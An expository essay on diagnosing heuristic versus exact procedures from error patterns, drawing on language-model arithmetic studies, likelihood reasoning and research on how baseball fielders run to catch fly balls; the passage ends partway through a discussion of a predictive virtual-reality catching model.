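# Diagnosing heuristic versus exact computation from systematic errors and out-of-distribution failures

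## Heuristics, exact procedures and what an error can be evidence of

A correct answer often does not show how a person, animal or computer program reached it. Two different procedures can give the same answers on every easy case and differ only on hard or unusual ones, so researchers in psychology, biology and computer science use mistakes as evidence of which procedure produced them. This evidence can be ambiguous, because different procedures can also fail in the same way.

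Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a baseball fielder reaches a falling ball by following a simple rule, the gaze heuristic: look at the ball, start running, and adjust the running speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. A player who does this arrives where the ball comes down without computing the spot, and can ignore the ball's initial distance and speed, the air resistance, the wind and the spin. Another explanation is that the fielder's brain works out the ball's trajectory and the fielder then runs to the landing point. Gigerenzer and Brighton quote and reject the biologist Richard Dawkins's statement that such a player behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations".

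A large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, may add two long numbers by something like the school method, working column by column and carrying. Or it may combine partial cues, none of which amounts to addition. For 226 + 68, one component that responds to sums in the 290s and another that responds to sums ending in 4 are together enough to produce 294. On a short sum both methods give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

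### Heuristic and exact procedures

*Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as efficient processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. That definition is slightly too broad here because it includes some exact procedures. For example, checking only the last digit of a number to see whether it is even ignores most of the number but is never wrong, since the other digits don't affect the answer.

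*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. It defines a comparison rule *f* as a heuristic if *f* disagrees with the correct rule *g* for at least one pair of quantities in the domain. Comparing only the numerals is a heuristic under this definition because it wrongly picks 110 cm over 1.2 m, but it is always correct when both quantities have the same unit. A heuristic, then, is a procedure that uses only some of the relevant information and gives good or even exactly right answers over a limited range of inputs, with no guarantee outside it.

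An exact computation gives the right answer for every input in its domain if it starts from true premises and no step contains an error. An example is converting two lengths to centimetres and then comparing them.

An exact procedure can be fast, such as looking up 7 × 8 in a correct table, and a heuristic can be slow. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe an ant that estimates the area of a candidate nest by running about inside it for a fixed period while laying a scent trail, then leaving, returning and running about again to see how often it crosses the old trail. This slow heuristic is also remarkably precise. In nests of half the area, the ants crossed their trails 1.96 times as often, where perfect inverse proportion would give 2. The distinction also doesn't depend on whether a procedure is innate or learned, since a child at school can learn long addition or a trick for guessing answers,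 and training can in principle give a network either.

Heuristics need not be less accurate than more elaborate methods. Across 20 data sets that Gigerenzer and Brighton review, a rule called take-the-best predicted new cases better than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting many cues. Take-the-best goes through the cues in order of reliability and decides on the first one that separates the two options. It looked up 2.4 cues on average, while regression used 7.7. The guarantee of exact computation, as defined above, holds only when the premises are true. Regression does its arithmetic without error, but its weights are estimates from a limited sample and may be wrong.

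One system may also contain both heuristic and exact procedures, as Sasaki and colleagues say of their own models. A small exploratory analysis in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that network units that look like separate heuristics, such as one that responds to even results, may be parts of a larger mechanism that handles a sum digit by digit. The question "heuristic or exact?" is therefore about how a system produced a particular set of answers, and it may have no single answer for the whole system.

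To find where a heuristic stops working, an experimenter needs inputs unlike those the system trained or practised on, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. These can be unfamiliar in more than one respect at once, which makes failures harder to diagnose. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) separates two of these respects in small networks trained on two-digit addition. One test keeps the familiar values from 0 to 99 but writes them in a three-digit layout. Others use sums of three-digit numbers, first without a carry into the hundreds column (241 + 320) and then with one (289 + 173). A failure on the new layout alone is not evidence about whether the network can carry.

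### From a pattern of errors to a procedure

A systematic error is one whose size, direction or location an observer can predict from the input. A failure signature is a pattern of systematic errors that one candidate computation would produce and its rivals would not. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) recommend looking for such patterns in both animals and machines, rather than asking only whether the subject solves the problem, because many cognitive processes can produce any one behaviour.

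Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty of inferring mechanism from behaviour with two clocks that look identical and show the same time, so watching the hands does not reveal which is driven by clockwork and which by a microchip. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that the older term for such a pair is weakly equivalent, while strong equivalence also requires the same algorithm. Errors can help distinguish the clocks, because the clockwork one tends to lose time as its spring runs down and the other has no spring.

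Set out in full, the inference from errors runs as follows, with H for the heuristic and E for its exact rival:

1. A system that ran H would tend to make errors of pattern S.
2. A system that ran E would not.
3. This system makes errors of pattern S.
4. H and E are the only serious candidates.

Therefore the system probably runs H. With premises 1 and 3 alone, the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent: if H then S; S; therefore H. Guest and Martin find this fallacy in neuroscience, where researchers move from "this network's activity correlates with brain data" to "this network does what the brain does". Premise 2 makes an error useful as evidence, but establishing it requires finding out how the exact procedure would fail. Authors often leave premise 4 unstated.

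The comparison has a standard numerical form, the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(S | H) / P(S | E)

The numerator is the probability of the observed pattern if the system runs H, and the denominator is its probability if the system runs E. According to the law of likelihood (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*), the evidence supports H over E when the ratio exceeds 1, and the ratio measures the strength of that support.

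Suppose a model either compares numerals (H) or converts units and then compares (E), and that either procedure misfires at random on one question in ten. An experimenter asks five questions like the one about 110 cm and 1.2 m, where the larger numeral belongs to the smaller quantity. The model gets the first four wrong and the last one right. The probability of that sequence is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066, under H and 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or 0.00009, under E. The sequence is therefore 729 times as probable under H as under E. Only this ratio matters for choosing between H and E, even though 0.066 is itself a small probability.

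If the experimenter instead asks about 110 cm and 95 cm, both procedures give the right answer nine times in ten, so every reply, right or wrong, contributes a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Even a thousand correct answers to such questions would not help distinguish the two procedures.

The conclusion to draw from a ratio of 729 also depends on the prior odds. Someone who initially thought conversion a hundred times more likely than the numeral rule should end up favouring the numeral rule by about 7 to 1. Statisticians disagree about whether such prior odds belong in the analysis. Likelihoodists report only the ratio, while the school of Fisher and of Neyman and Pearson rejects the law of likelihood altogether. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) objects to the law on the grounds that anyone who looks for a rival hypothesis that fits better can easily find one. In the example, the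 hypothesis "wrong on the first four questions and right on the fifth" gives the observed sequence a probability of 1 and so beats the numeral rule by about 15 to 1, but nobody should believe it, because it was written to match the data. The remedy is to fix the candidate hypotheses before looking at the errors, or to test them on fresh questions.

The opposite fault is a hypothesis too vague to have a likelihood. For example, "the model uses some heuristic" fits nearly any set of mistakes but doesn't give any of them a definite probability. Gigerenzer and Brighton complain similarly that in their own field, one-word labels such as "availability" and "representativeness" replaced worked-out models of what people do.

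The models that Sasaki and colleagues tested were accurate when two quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were nearly equal. A model that weighs a numeral cue against a unit cue would produce this pattern, but so would one that converts the units exactly and then compares the results slightly imprecisely. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that a curve of accuracy against difficulty does not show which procedure a model follows.

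A finer prediction did separate the two accounts. When metric lengths were nearly equal, two crude cues (which numeral is larger and which unit is larger) accounted for 76% of the variation in the preferences of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, while the true difference between the lengths accounted for 2%. Part of that gap arises because the pairs were chosen for being nearly equal, so the true difference could hardly vary. The 76% is harder to explain away, since there is no reason a blurred conversion would make preferences follow the raw numerals. Sasaki and colleagues still decline to rule out exact computation. I think they are right, because they compared a list of candidates and premise 4 depends on how good that list is.

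These inferences also assume that the system uses one procedure throughout. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fitted a formula to three models' accuracy on addition, assuming that each model used the same procedure at every length. The formula fit two of the models but failed completely for Google's Gemini Pro. When the prompt dictated a digit-by-digit algorithm, the formula fit Gemini Pro too, which suggests but does not prove that the model had been switching methods as the numbers grew.

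### Four sources of systematic error

Predictable mistakes can have causes other than a rule of thumb. If someone says that 11 inches is longer than 1 foot, there are at least four possible explanations.

1. A rule of thumb has left its range. The person compares numerals, and 11 is more than 1.
2. An otherwise exact procedure has a bug, a fixed fault that gives the same wrong answer whenever something triggers it. The person multiplies feet by 12 but always drops the first digit of a two-digit product, so that 1 foot becomes 2 inches.
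3. An exact inference starts from a false premise. The person believes that a foot has ten inches, and reasons correctly from there.
4. A limit on memory, input format or output gets in the way. The person knows the conversion, but the question came in the middle of a long spoken list and they lost track of the units.

The wrong answer is the same in each case, so on this question the likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations may be close to 1. Other questions can distinguish them. Someone who believes a foot has ten inches will correctly compare 9 inches with 1 foot, while the numeral rule and the bug both give the wrong answer. With 3 inches and 2 feet, the bug still gives the right answer (24 becomes 4, which is more than 3), and only the numeral rule fails. If the error came from memory, presenting the question alone and in writing should eliminate it.

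A slip, by contrast, is an occasional failure to carry out a step of a correct procedure, and a second attempt at the same question may well succeed. Slips can still make accuracy fall along a very regular curve as problems get longer, even though nobody can predict which digit will be wrong. If each difficult step fails independently with probability *p*, a problem with *n* such steps is solved correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 74% for *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 15. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that carry errors in several language models followed this pattern fairly closely.

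Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance because of slips and limits, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student can fail a problem in their head but solve it at once with pen and paper.

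A language model can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the capacity being tested. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which Hu and Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar both by asking which of two numbered sentences was better English and by checking directly which sentence the model gave the higher probability. The direct check often made the models look more competent, because it did not also require them to judge a sentence explicitly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, context length (how much text a model can take in at once) and constraints on output among the factors that can lower performance, and warns that one failure does not prove that a model lacks a capacity.

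An appeal to hidden competence can excuse any error, so it is justified only if it comes with a prediction that the errors will shrink when the experimenter removes the supposed limit. Even then, some cases are hard to classify. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks in which a general algorithm for an arithmetic task coexists with memorised answers or a cruder algorithm that interferes with it. The resulting errors come from a heuristic, but the network also has the exact procedure.

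### How a language model reads and writes numbers

One limit of the fourth kind that comes up often is the way language models receive numbers. Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into chunks, or tokens, and the network receives one code for each token. According to Bie and colleagues, the tokenizer for GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, groups digits in threes from the left and leaves any remainder at the end, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while 6789 becomes 678 and 9. The 123 then stands for 123 hundreds and the 678 for 678 tens, and the network has to account for this difference to add the two numbers correctly. Other models, including Google's Gemma 3, receive each digit as its own token.

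Writing the answer poses a separate problem because the model produces it one token at a time from left to right, while carries move from right to left. For example, 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000, so a change in the last column can alter the first digit of the answer. A model that must reply with only the answer has to choose that digit before writing any of the others. If it can write out its working, it can add the columns from right to left first, as a person does on paper, and then predict the answer from that text.

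## Recorded running paths of fielders, and planners that run the same curves

Researchers studied how fielders ran because a successful catch does not show whether the fielder followed a visual rule or calculated the ball's trajectory. They argued that a fielder who had computed the landing point would run straight to it and wait, while one following a visual rule might take a curved path or still be running when the ball came down.

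McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, also gave a reason to doubt that fielders could do the calculation in time. When a machine 45 m from a fielder launches balls at 45 degrees, those launched at about 22, 24 and 26 m/s land 5 m in front of the fielder, at the fielder's feet and 5 m behind, respectively. The three flights barely differ in the first 840 milliseconds, yet by then the fielders in their study had set off in the right direction on 74% of catches.

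The argument from the running path depends on the premise that a fielder who had calculated the landing point would not run this way. McLeod and Dienes wrote that such a fielder would "presumably" go there and wait, but they did not test this.

### Chapman's result

The best-known visual rule comes from an analysis that Seville Chapman published in 1968. Suppose a ball leaves the ground with horizontal speed *v* and lands *T* seconds later. Without air resistance, and with *g* for the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), its height at time *t* is

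y = (g/2) · t · (T − t)

A fielder standing at the landing point is a horizontal distance v(T − t) from the ball. The tangent of the ball's elevation angle α is its height divided by that distance (ignoring the height of the fielder's eyes):

tan α = (g/2) · t · (T − t) / [v(T − t)] = gt / (2v)

The factor T − t cancels, so the tangent rises at the constant rate g/(2v). With *v* = 10 m/s and a flight of 3 seconds, the ball lands 30 m away and the tangent rises by 0.49 every second.

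A fielder standing 5 m too deep, at 35 m, is at a distance of 35 − 10*t* from the ball, and nothing cancels. The table gives the tangent for this fielder, for one at the right spot and for one standing 5 m too close.

| Time (s) | At the landing point | 5 m too deep | 5 m too close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.96 |
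| 2.5 | 1.23 | 0.61 | ball overhead |

For the fielder who is too deep, the tangent rises by 0.204 in the first half-second, then by 0.188, 0.159 and 0.102, and then it falls. This deceleration is the cue to run in. For the fielder who is too close, the tangent accelerates, which is the cue to run back. Neither fielder needs to know the ball's distance or speed.

If the deep fielder runs in at a steady 1.67 m/s, covering the 5 m in exactly 3 seconds, the gap to the ball closes at 11.67 m/s and the tangent again rises at a constant rate, now 0.42 per second. Open Book Publishers' *Problem 58* works through both the standing and the running case for a ball struck from any height.

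The result is useful as a rule only if it also holds in reverse, so that a fielder who keeps the tangent rising steadily must reach the ball. McLeod and Dienes give a simple argument that it does. If the tangent has risen at a constant rate, it is still positive and finite when the ball lands. The ball's height is then zero, so the ratio of height to distance can stay positive only if the distance has also shrunk to zero. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the flight, so the rule also works with air resistance, which can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40%.

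In theory, any constant rate works, but fielders' running speed is limited. In *No free lunch in ball catching*, Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018) simulated a fielder standing 10 m too deep for a ball launched at 30 m/s. Holding the tangent's rate at 0.2085 allows the fielder to run steadily. When the rate was held at 0.1885 instead, the fielder ran away from the ball for the first 0.8 seconds but still made the catch.

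Gigerenzer and Brighton simplify the gaze heuristic when they say the fielder holds the angle of gaze constant. McLeod and Dienes point out that a fielder who did this while the ball was still rising could start by running backward for a ball that was going to land in front of them.

### Three rules for choosing a path

Psychologists call the rule derived from Chapman's result optical acceleration cancellation (OAC). The fielder runs forward or backward at whatever speed keeps the acceleration of tan α at zero:

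d²(tan α)/dt² = 0

OAC is enough to guide a fielder when the ball comes straight at them. When the ball is hit to the side, OAC doesn't determine the path, because at any moment a whole circle of positions on the ground gives the required elevation angle. Chapman suggested also keeping the bearing, the compass direction from the fielder to the ball, constant. *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching* (McLeod, Reed and Dienes, 2006) relaxed this second condition by letting the fielder's gaze turn sideways at a constant rate as it follows the ball. Constant bearing is the special case in which that rate is zero.

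McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, proposed a single rule for both directions. Imagine a camera on the fielder's head that records the ball's image against the background. Under their linear optical trajectory (LOT) rule, the fielder runs so that this image climbs away from home plate, where the batter stands, in a straight line. If β is the sideways angle between home plate and the ball as the fielder sees them, the rule is

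tan α / tan β = constant

If the ball's image curves downward, the ball will drop in front of the fielder, and if it curves upward, the ball will go over the fielder's head.

They preferred LOT mainly because people are poor at judging acceleration but good at judging whether a line is curved. In the example above, the deep fielder would have to notice that the tangent's rate of rise fell by 8% between the first half-second and the second. Höfer and colleagues reply that the fielder could compare the present rate with the rate at the start, which requires only velocities. That answers the objection in principle, but the fielder would still have to detect the same small difference.

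According to McBeath and colleagues, OAC with sideways alignment predicts a straight run at constant speed for a ball on a parabola, while LOT predicts a path that curves outward and a speed that rises and then falls. Their paper therefore used the curve as evidence for LOT over OAC, both of which are heuristics. They had already set aside the idea that fielders derive the landing point from a parabola, citing earlier research that people do this very badly. In the press, the contrast was instead between a heuristic and a calculation, with the Los Angeles Times' *Outfielders Use Eyes, Not Head* (1995) reporting that the brain uses a simple rule rather than computing where the ball is heading.

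### What the recordings showed

McBeath and colleagues ran two experiments, each with two college students who had some outfield experience. In the first, a camera on a tower filmed the students as they ran between 2 and 15 m to catch balls launched from about 50 m away. Of the 28 runs in the main analysis, 71% curved and 75% varied in speed, both as LOT predicts. Only 3% had the constant speed that OAC predicts.

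In the second experiment the fielder carried a camera on one shoulder. Over 27 catches, a straight line through the ball's image accounted for a median of 96% of the variation in its direction, as LOT requires. But a straight line also accounted for more than 99% of the variation in tan α over time, as OAC requires.

Neither percentage is as impressive as it sounds, because a straight line fits almost any smoothly rising curve well. In the worked example, a fielder stands still 5 m too deep and will miss the ball, yet a straight line fits the tangent to over 98% during the first two seconds.

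McLeod and Dienes used a stricter test. They filmed six skilled catchers, including a professional footballer and a man who had played professional-level cricket, running forward or backward for balls from a bowling machine. For each run, they calculated the acceleration of tan α that the fielder saw and the acceleration he would have seen on a run that missed the ball by 2 m. The actual values stayed close to zero and within the limits set by the misses. The acceleration differed reliably from zero or drifted in only one of 15 successful catches sampled from a single fielder, and in two of 27 catches sampled from the others.

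These balls came straight at the fielders, so their paths could not curve sideways, and the evidence against calculation came from their speed. Unless they had only a metre or two to go, they were still moving when they made the catch. McLeod and Dienes then raised the launch angle from 45 to 64 degrees, which kept the ball in the air for about 4 seconds instead of 3. A fielder with 8 to 10 m to cover ran more slowly instead of using the extra second to get there early, and again arrived at the same time as the ball. They argued that this was a pointless risk if he knew where the ball would land.

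The researchers had not asked the fielders where the ball would land, so they left open the possibility that fielders know the spot but do not use that knowledge while running.

### The dispute over LOT

McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2001), in *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory*, tested LOT on a wider range of flights. They projected tennis balls from a height of almost 15 m to six amateur players and analysed 165 catches. Most of the paths curved, as in the 1995 study, but the timing of the fielders' movements explained the curve more simply. The fielders began running left or right an average of 220 milliseconds before they began running forward or backward, and the sideways movement came first on 161 of the 165 catches. Someone who covers part of the sideways distance first will run a curve whatever rule they follow afterwards. On this account, the paths curve because one of two cues becomes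 clear sooner than the other.

They also checked whether each theory's cue, measured before the fielder began moving forward or backward, indicated the correct direction to run. LOT's cue was right on 51 of 88 catches, no better than chance, while OAC's was right on 81. The ball's image usually curved downward even when the ball was going over the fielder's head, and under LOT a downward curve means "run forward".

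In a second experiment, five cricketers repeatedly caught balls on the same trajectory from four starting positions. The tangent of α always rose almost linearly, but the tangent of β sometimes rose, sometimes levelled off and sometimes fell, even when the same player ran from the same position. This is inconsistent with LOT, which requires the two tangents to change together.

The sideways angle reached 71 degrees in the roof experiment, compared with 8 degrees in the 1995 data, so a defender of LOT could object that balls thrown off a roof are unlike a baseball hit from 50 m away. McLeod and colleagues answer that the geometry of LOT does not restrict it to small angles, and that the flights in their second experiment were the ordinary kind that children learn to catch with.

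The most direct test reused data that had been published as support for LOT. A fielder who makes a catch continually removes the guiding cue by running, so little of it remains to measure. When the ball is out of reach, the fielder cannot remove the cue. Shaffer and McBeath had published examples of such misses and argued that they supported LOT because the ball's image moved in a nearly straight line. McLeod, Reed and Dienes replotted three of these examples in *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use*, all of them balls that passed over the fielder's head. In each case the image curved downward, which is the cue to run forward under LOT, while tan α accelerated, which is the cue to run back under OAC. Three examples are not many, but the two theories predict opposite running directions for these misses, and a near-perfect linear fit had hidden the difference.

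The recorded paths hardly distinguished the two theories. In their 2006 paper, McLeod and colleagues simulated a generalized-OAC fielder and a LOT fielder on the 165 flights from the roof. On average, the generalized-OAC fielder stayed within 19.0 cm of the real fielder's position and the LOT fielder within 22.4 cm. This difference was statistically reliable but only 3.4 cm, while the error in measuring the real fielder's position was 15.9 cm. The comparison also covered less than a second of running, because both simulated fielders copied the real one for the first 0.6 seconds and the comparison stopped when the real fielder reached for the ball, typically after about 1.3 seconds.

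The 2006 simulation did not include a fielder who predicts the landing point. McLeod and colleagues dismissed that possibility because the fielders in the roof experiment were always moving when they made the catch. But they acknowledged that fielders in real games sometimes reach the spot early and wait. They showed that generalized OAC permits this when the fielder starts at about the right depth and has time to get into line with the ball, so waiting does not prove that a fielder calculated the landing point.

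*Navigational strategy used to intercept fly balls under real-world conditions* (Wang, McBeath and Sugar, 2014) gave LOT further support. Eleven experienced catchers ran for balls in a gymnasium while projectors filled one wall with drifting dots, which changed the shape of their running paths. When the dots drifted sideways in the same direction as the ball, the fielders ran more forward at first and then to the side, as LOT predicts if fielders judge the ball's direction against the background. But the dots could also mislead a fielder who used the background to estimate the ball's speed and calculated the landing point from that.

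Some failures also occur in ordinary baseball. In *Paradoxical pop-ups*, McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008) calculated the flight of balls hit almost straight up with heavy backspin. The spin produces a sideways force that can stop the ball's forward motion near the top of its flight or even make it loop. A fielder following OAC under such a ball would run one way and then the other, which matches the staggering seen even in professional infielders. Former major-league infielders said the model agrees with their experience.

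This change of direction is closer to a failure signature than a smooth curve is, because the heuristic predicts a particular mistake on a particular kind of ball. It still doesn't rule out calculation, since a fielder who computed the landing point assuming the ball would follow an ordinary arc would also have to keep revising the answer and change direction. The error would then come from a false assumption in an otherwise exact procedure.

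### A planner that takes the same path

In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016), Belousov, Neumann and colleagues simulated a fielder that predicts the ball's flight and examined how it ran. They treated catching as optimal control under uncertainty, which means choosing the actions with the best expected outcome when the true situation is only partly known.

The simulation tracks the ball's position and velocity in three dimensions, and the fielder's position and velocity on the ground and gaze direction. At each step the fielder can accelerate in a chosen direction and turn its gaze. The limits on running come from human data, including Usain Bolt's sprint times, and the fielder runs more slowly backward than forward.

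The fielder does not have direct access to the state. It receives noisy measurements, and the variance of the error in the ball's position is

σ² = s · [σ²max(1 − cos Ω) + σ²min]

where *s* is the distance to the ball and Ω is the angle between the ball and the direction of gaze. A ball at the centre of vision gives the best measurement, and looking away makes the measurement worse. From these measurements the fielder maintains an estimate of the state, together with a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.

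The plan minimises a total cost with four parts:

J = (predicted distance from the ball at landing)² + final uncertainty + uncertainty during the run + effort

Each part has its own weight, and effort is a weighted sum of the squared controls. The fielder plans for the rest of the flight, carries out the first step, takes a new measurement and plans again.

Belousov and colleagues tested this simulated fielder on a task from the human experiments, in which the ball flew 15 m in 3 seconds and the fielder started about 6 m from the landing point. The simulated fielder ran a curve, as people do. The tangent of α rose linearly (OAC), the bearing stayed constant to within 5 degrees (constant bearing), the direction of gaze oscillated around the bearing (the tracking part of generalized OAC), and tan β rose in proportion to tan α (LOT). All four published heuristics fit the run about as precisely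 as they had fit the human runs, although none of them was in the program.

A simpler calculation shows why even a fielder who knows the landing point need not hurry there. Suppose a runner starts from rest *D* metres from the spot, has exactly *T* seconds, and minimises squared acceleration summed over the run. The best acceleration at time *t* is 3*D*(*T* − *t*)/*T*³, which is highest at the start and falls steadily. The runner reaches the spot together with the ball at a speed of 3*D*/(2*T*), one and a half times the average speed of the run. For a run of 9 m, that is 4.5 m/s for a ball in the air for 3 seconds and 3.4 m/s for one in the air for 4.

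So this runner is still moving at the catch, and runs more slowly when the ball takes longer to come down. McLeod and Dienes had taken these same two behaviors in fielders as signs that the fielders did not know where to go. Squared acceleration is a crude measure of human effort, but the argument requires only that the runner has some reason to save energy and gains nothing by arriving early.

In a second simulation, the ball flew over the fielder's head and was going to land too far away to reach by running backward or sideways. The simulated fielder turned its back on the ball, ran at full speed, and then turned to find the ball again. None of the four heuristics described this run, not even the last part, when the fielder was watching the ball again. The best outfielders reportedly do something similar. A fielder who isn't looking at the ball cannot be adjusting to its current angle,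 so these catches are stronger evidence that fielders predict than curved paths are that they don't.

Belousov and colleagues then varied the noise in the ball's flight and the simulated fielder's reaction time. When predictions were reliable and delays were long, the fielder ran straight to the predicted point. When predictions were unreliable, it alternated between predicting and reacting, turning to look at the ball several times, or only reacted if its starting position let it watch the ball throughout. When noise and delay were both large, it missed. The same program looked like it was following a rule of thumb in some conditions and calculating in others. A baseball outfielder has about 3 seconds to run and a reaction delay of about 0.2 seconds, which falls in the range where continuous tracking is best.

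Belousov and colleagues say that what looks like a bag of simple tricks "is actually the optimal solution" to the control problem. This is a fair description of their simulation, but it does not show that people solve the problem this way. The researchers compared the simulated runs with the general pattern of human runs, not with individual recorded paths, and their ball flew on a parabola with random disturbances but no air resistance. They also did not vary the weights in the cost function, so it is unclear which part of the model bends the path. A person who simply followed OAC would run much the same path without computing any costs.

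### When each method does better

Höfer and colleagues looked for conditions that would distinguish the two approaches. Some of their simulated fielders used Cartesian control, in which they estimated the positions and velocities of the ball and themselves, predicted the landing point and ran toward it. The others used angular control, following Chapman's rule to move forward and backward and keeping a constant bearing to move sideways. Both groups caught the ball well in ideal conditions.

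Cartesian control did better when random noise disturbed the measurements or the flight, because it averages over many measurements using a model of how balls move. Angular control relies on how quickly an angle is changing, which is hard to measure when there is noise. But when the ball met air resistance that the Cartesian fielder's model left out, the fielder's predictions were systematically wrong and it performed worse. Angular control still worked with air resistance because it does not use a model of the ball's flight. Any planner that relies on the wrong flight model has the same disadvantage as the Cartesian fielder, including the one that Belousov and colleagues built.

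Höfer and colleagues also had a general-purpose optimisation program search for a good policy for converting camera input directly into running, without giving it Chapman's rule. In the two-dimensional version of the task, it found a policy equivalent to that rule. Whether a policy is optimal is therefore a separate question from whether the fielder predicts anything. In their view, the two approaches differ in the information they use. An angular fielder cannot predict the next angle from the present one alone, because two balls can appear at the same angle at the same moment while one is rising faster in the field of view.

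A curved path is therefore evidence against a planner that predicts the landing point early, runs there as fast as it can and waits, because such a planner would rarely produce the runs that the cameras recorded. The planner that Belousov and colleagues built readily produces them, so the likelihood ratio between that planner and a heuristic, given a curved path, is close to 1, and filming more ordinary catches would do little to change it. Brown University (2010), announcing a study by William Warren's team, likewise noted that all three models under test could predict successful catches and similar running paths, so the team used virtual reality to make the ball fly in physically impossible ways.

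## Virtual-reality experiments that change the ball's flight or gravity

To distinguish a fielder who predicts the landing point from one who cancels optical acceleration, a researcher needs a flight on which the two would run differently. Baseball provides a few, such as the backspinning pop-ups that McBeath and colleagues analysed, but researchers cannot vary the features of those flights one at a time. Virtual reality makes this possible because researchers can program the ball's motion.

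Suppose a virtual ball has a horizontal speed of 10 m/s and is on course to land after 3 seconds, 30 m away, where a fielder is standing. Halfway through the flight, when the ball is 11 m up, the program doubles gravity. The ball lands 4.4 m in front of the fielder.

A fielder who calculated the landing point during the first second and relies on that answer will stay put and miss. A fielder following OAC will run in, because the tangent of the ball's elevation angle, which had been rising by 0.25 every half-second, rises by only 0.12 in the next half-second and then falls. A fielder who keeps recalculating will also run in, but will aim 1 m too deep because they wrongly assume normal gravity. Half a second after the change, they would use the ball's new height and speed to predict a landing point 26.6 m from the launch, but the ball will land at 25.6 m.

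### Flights that no real ball could follow

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (2009), by Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren. According to Brown University, the participants were eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players. Each wore a headset and ran freely in a 12 m by 12 m space while the researchers recorded the player's head and glove positions. On some trials the program changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight.

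A player who had predicted the landing point from the early part of the flight should have kept running toward where a normal ball would land. A player using OAC should have run forward or backward to cancel the new optical acceleration, with no matching change in sideways running. A player using LOT should have adjusted in both directions together, because LOT ties the ball's vertical angle to its sideways angle.

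The players ran forward or backward as OAC predicts. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore* (2010), Warren concluded that the research disproves the popular notion that outfielders predict the ball's full trajectory.

That is strong evidence against a single early prediction and against LOT, but much weaker evidence against a fielder who keeps recalculating. Zhao (2015), in *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target*, a doctoral thesis that Warren supervised, concedes that altering the flight cannot rule out the possibility that fielders use current information to update an internal model and then use that model to guide their running.

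Recording where fielders look doesn't settle the question either. Postma, den Otter and Zaal (2014), in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, found that people watched the ball 95.5% of the time on trials that ended in a catch. They take this as a sign of continuous visual control, but admit that someone who predicts could also watch the ball throughout.

Experimenters can also hide the ball for parts of its flight. In an experiment by Bennett and colleagues, cited by Zhao, people saw an approaching tennis ball only in 20-millisecond glimpses. Gaps of up to 40 milliseconds did not worsen their catching, but with gaps of 80 milliseconds they missed more often. Long gaps would impair catching both for someone who relies on current vision alone and for someone whose internal model goes out of date within a fraction of a second. Zhao therefore calls a rapidly decaying model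 untestable and sets it aside as needlessly complicated, which is a reason to prefer the simpler account but not evidence that it is true.

A false constant inside the model is easier to detect, because it produces errors even if the fielder updates the model all the time.

### Gravity 10% too strong

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, used this idea. They tested 12 people and excluded one whose eye tracking was too noisy. A virtual soccer ball flew from 40 m away and landed 3 m from the participant's starting position, in one of ten directions. Gravity was normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger, and the ball's diameter was 22 cm, 10% smaller or 10% larger. Each participant completed all 90 conditions ten times.

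The ball disappeared for the last 10% of its flight. Participants kept moving toward where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye height. They received no feedback on how well they had done.

Flights lasted between 3.15 and 3.85 seconds regardless of gravity. To land at the same place after the same time under stronger gravity, the ball had to launch faster and climb higher. In a 3.5-second flight, it rose 16.5 m above eye level instead of 15 m.

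The predictive model that Aguado and López-Moliner propose starts by estimating the time left before the ball returns to eye height:

Tc = 2sω / (gθ cos α)

Here *s* is the ball's diameter, θ the angle it spans in the fielder's view, α its elevation angle, ω the rate at which α increases, and *g* gravitational acceleration. At launch, cos α is 1 and the formula follows from school physics. Dividing *s* by θ gives the distance to the ball, and multiplying this by ω gives the ball's upward speed. A ball launched with upward speed *u* returns to its launch height after 2*u*/*g* seconds. For example, a 22 cm ball 40 m away spans 0.0055 radians, about a third of a degree. If its elevation angle is increasing at 0.43 radians per second, the formula gives 3.5 seconds.

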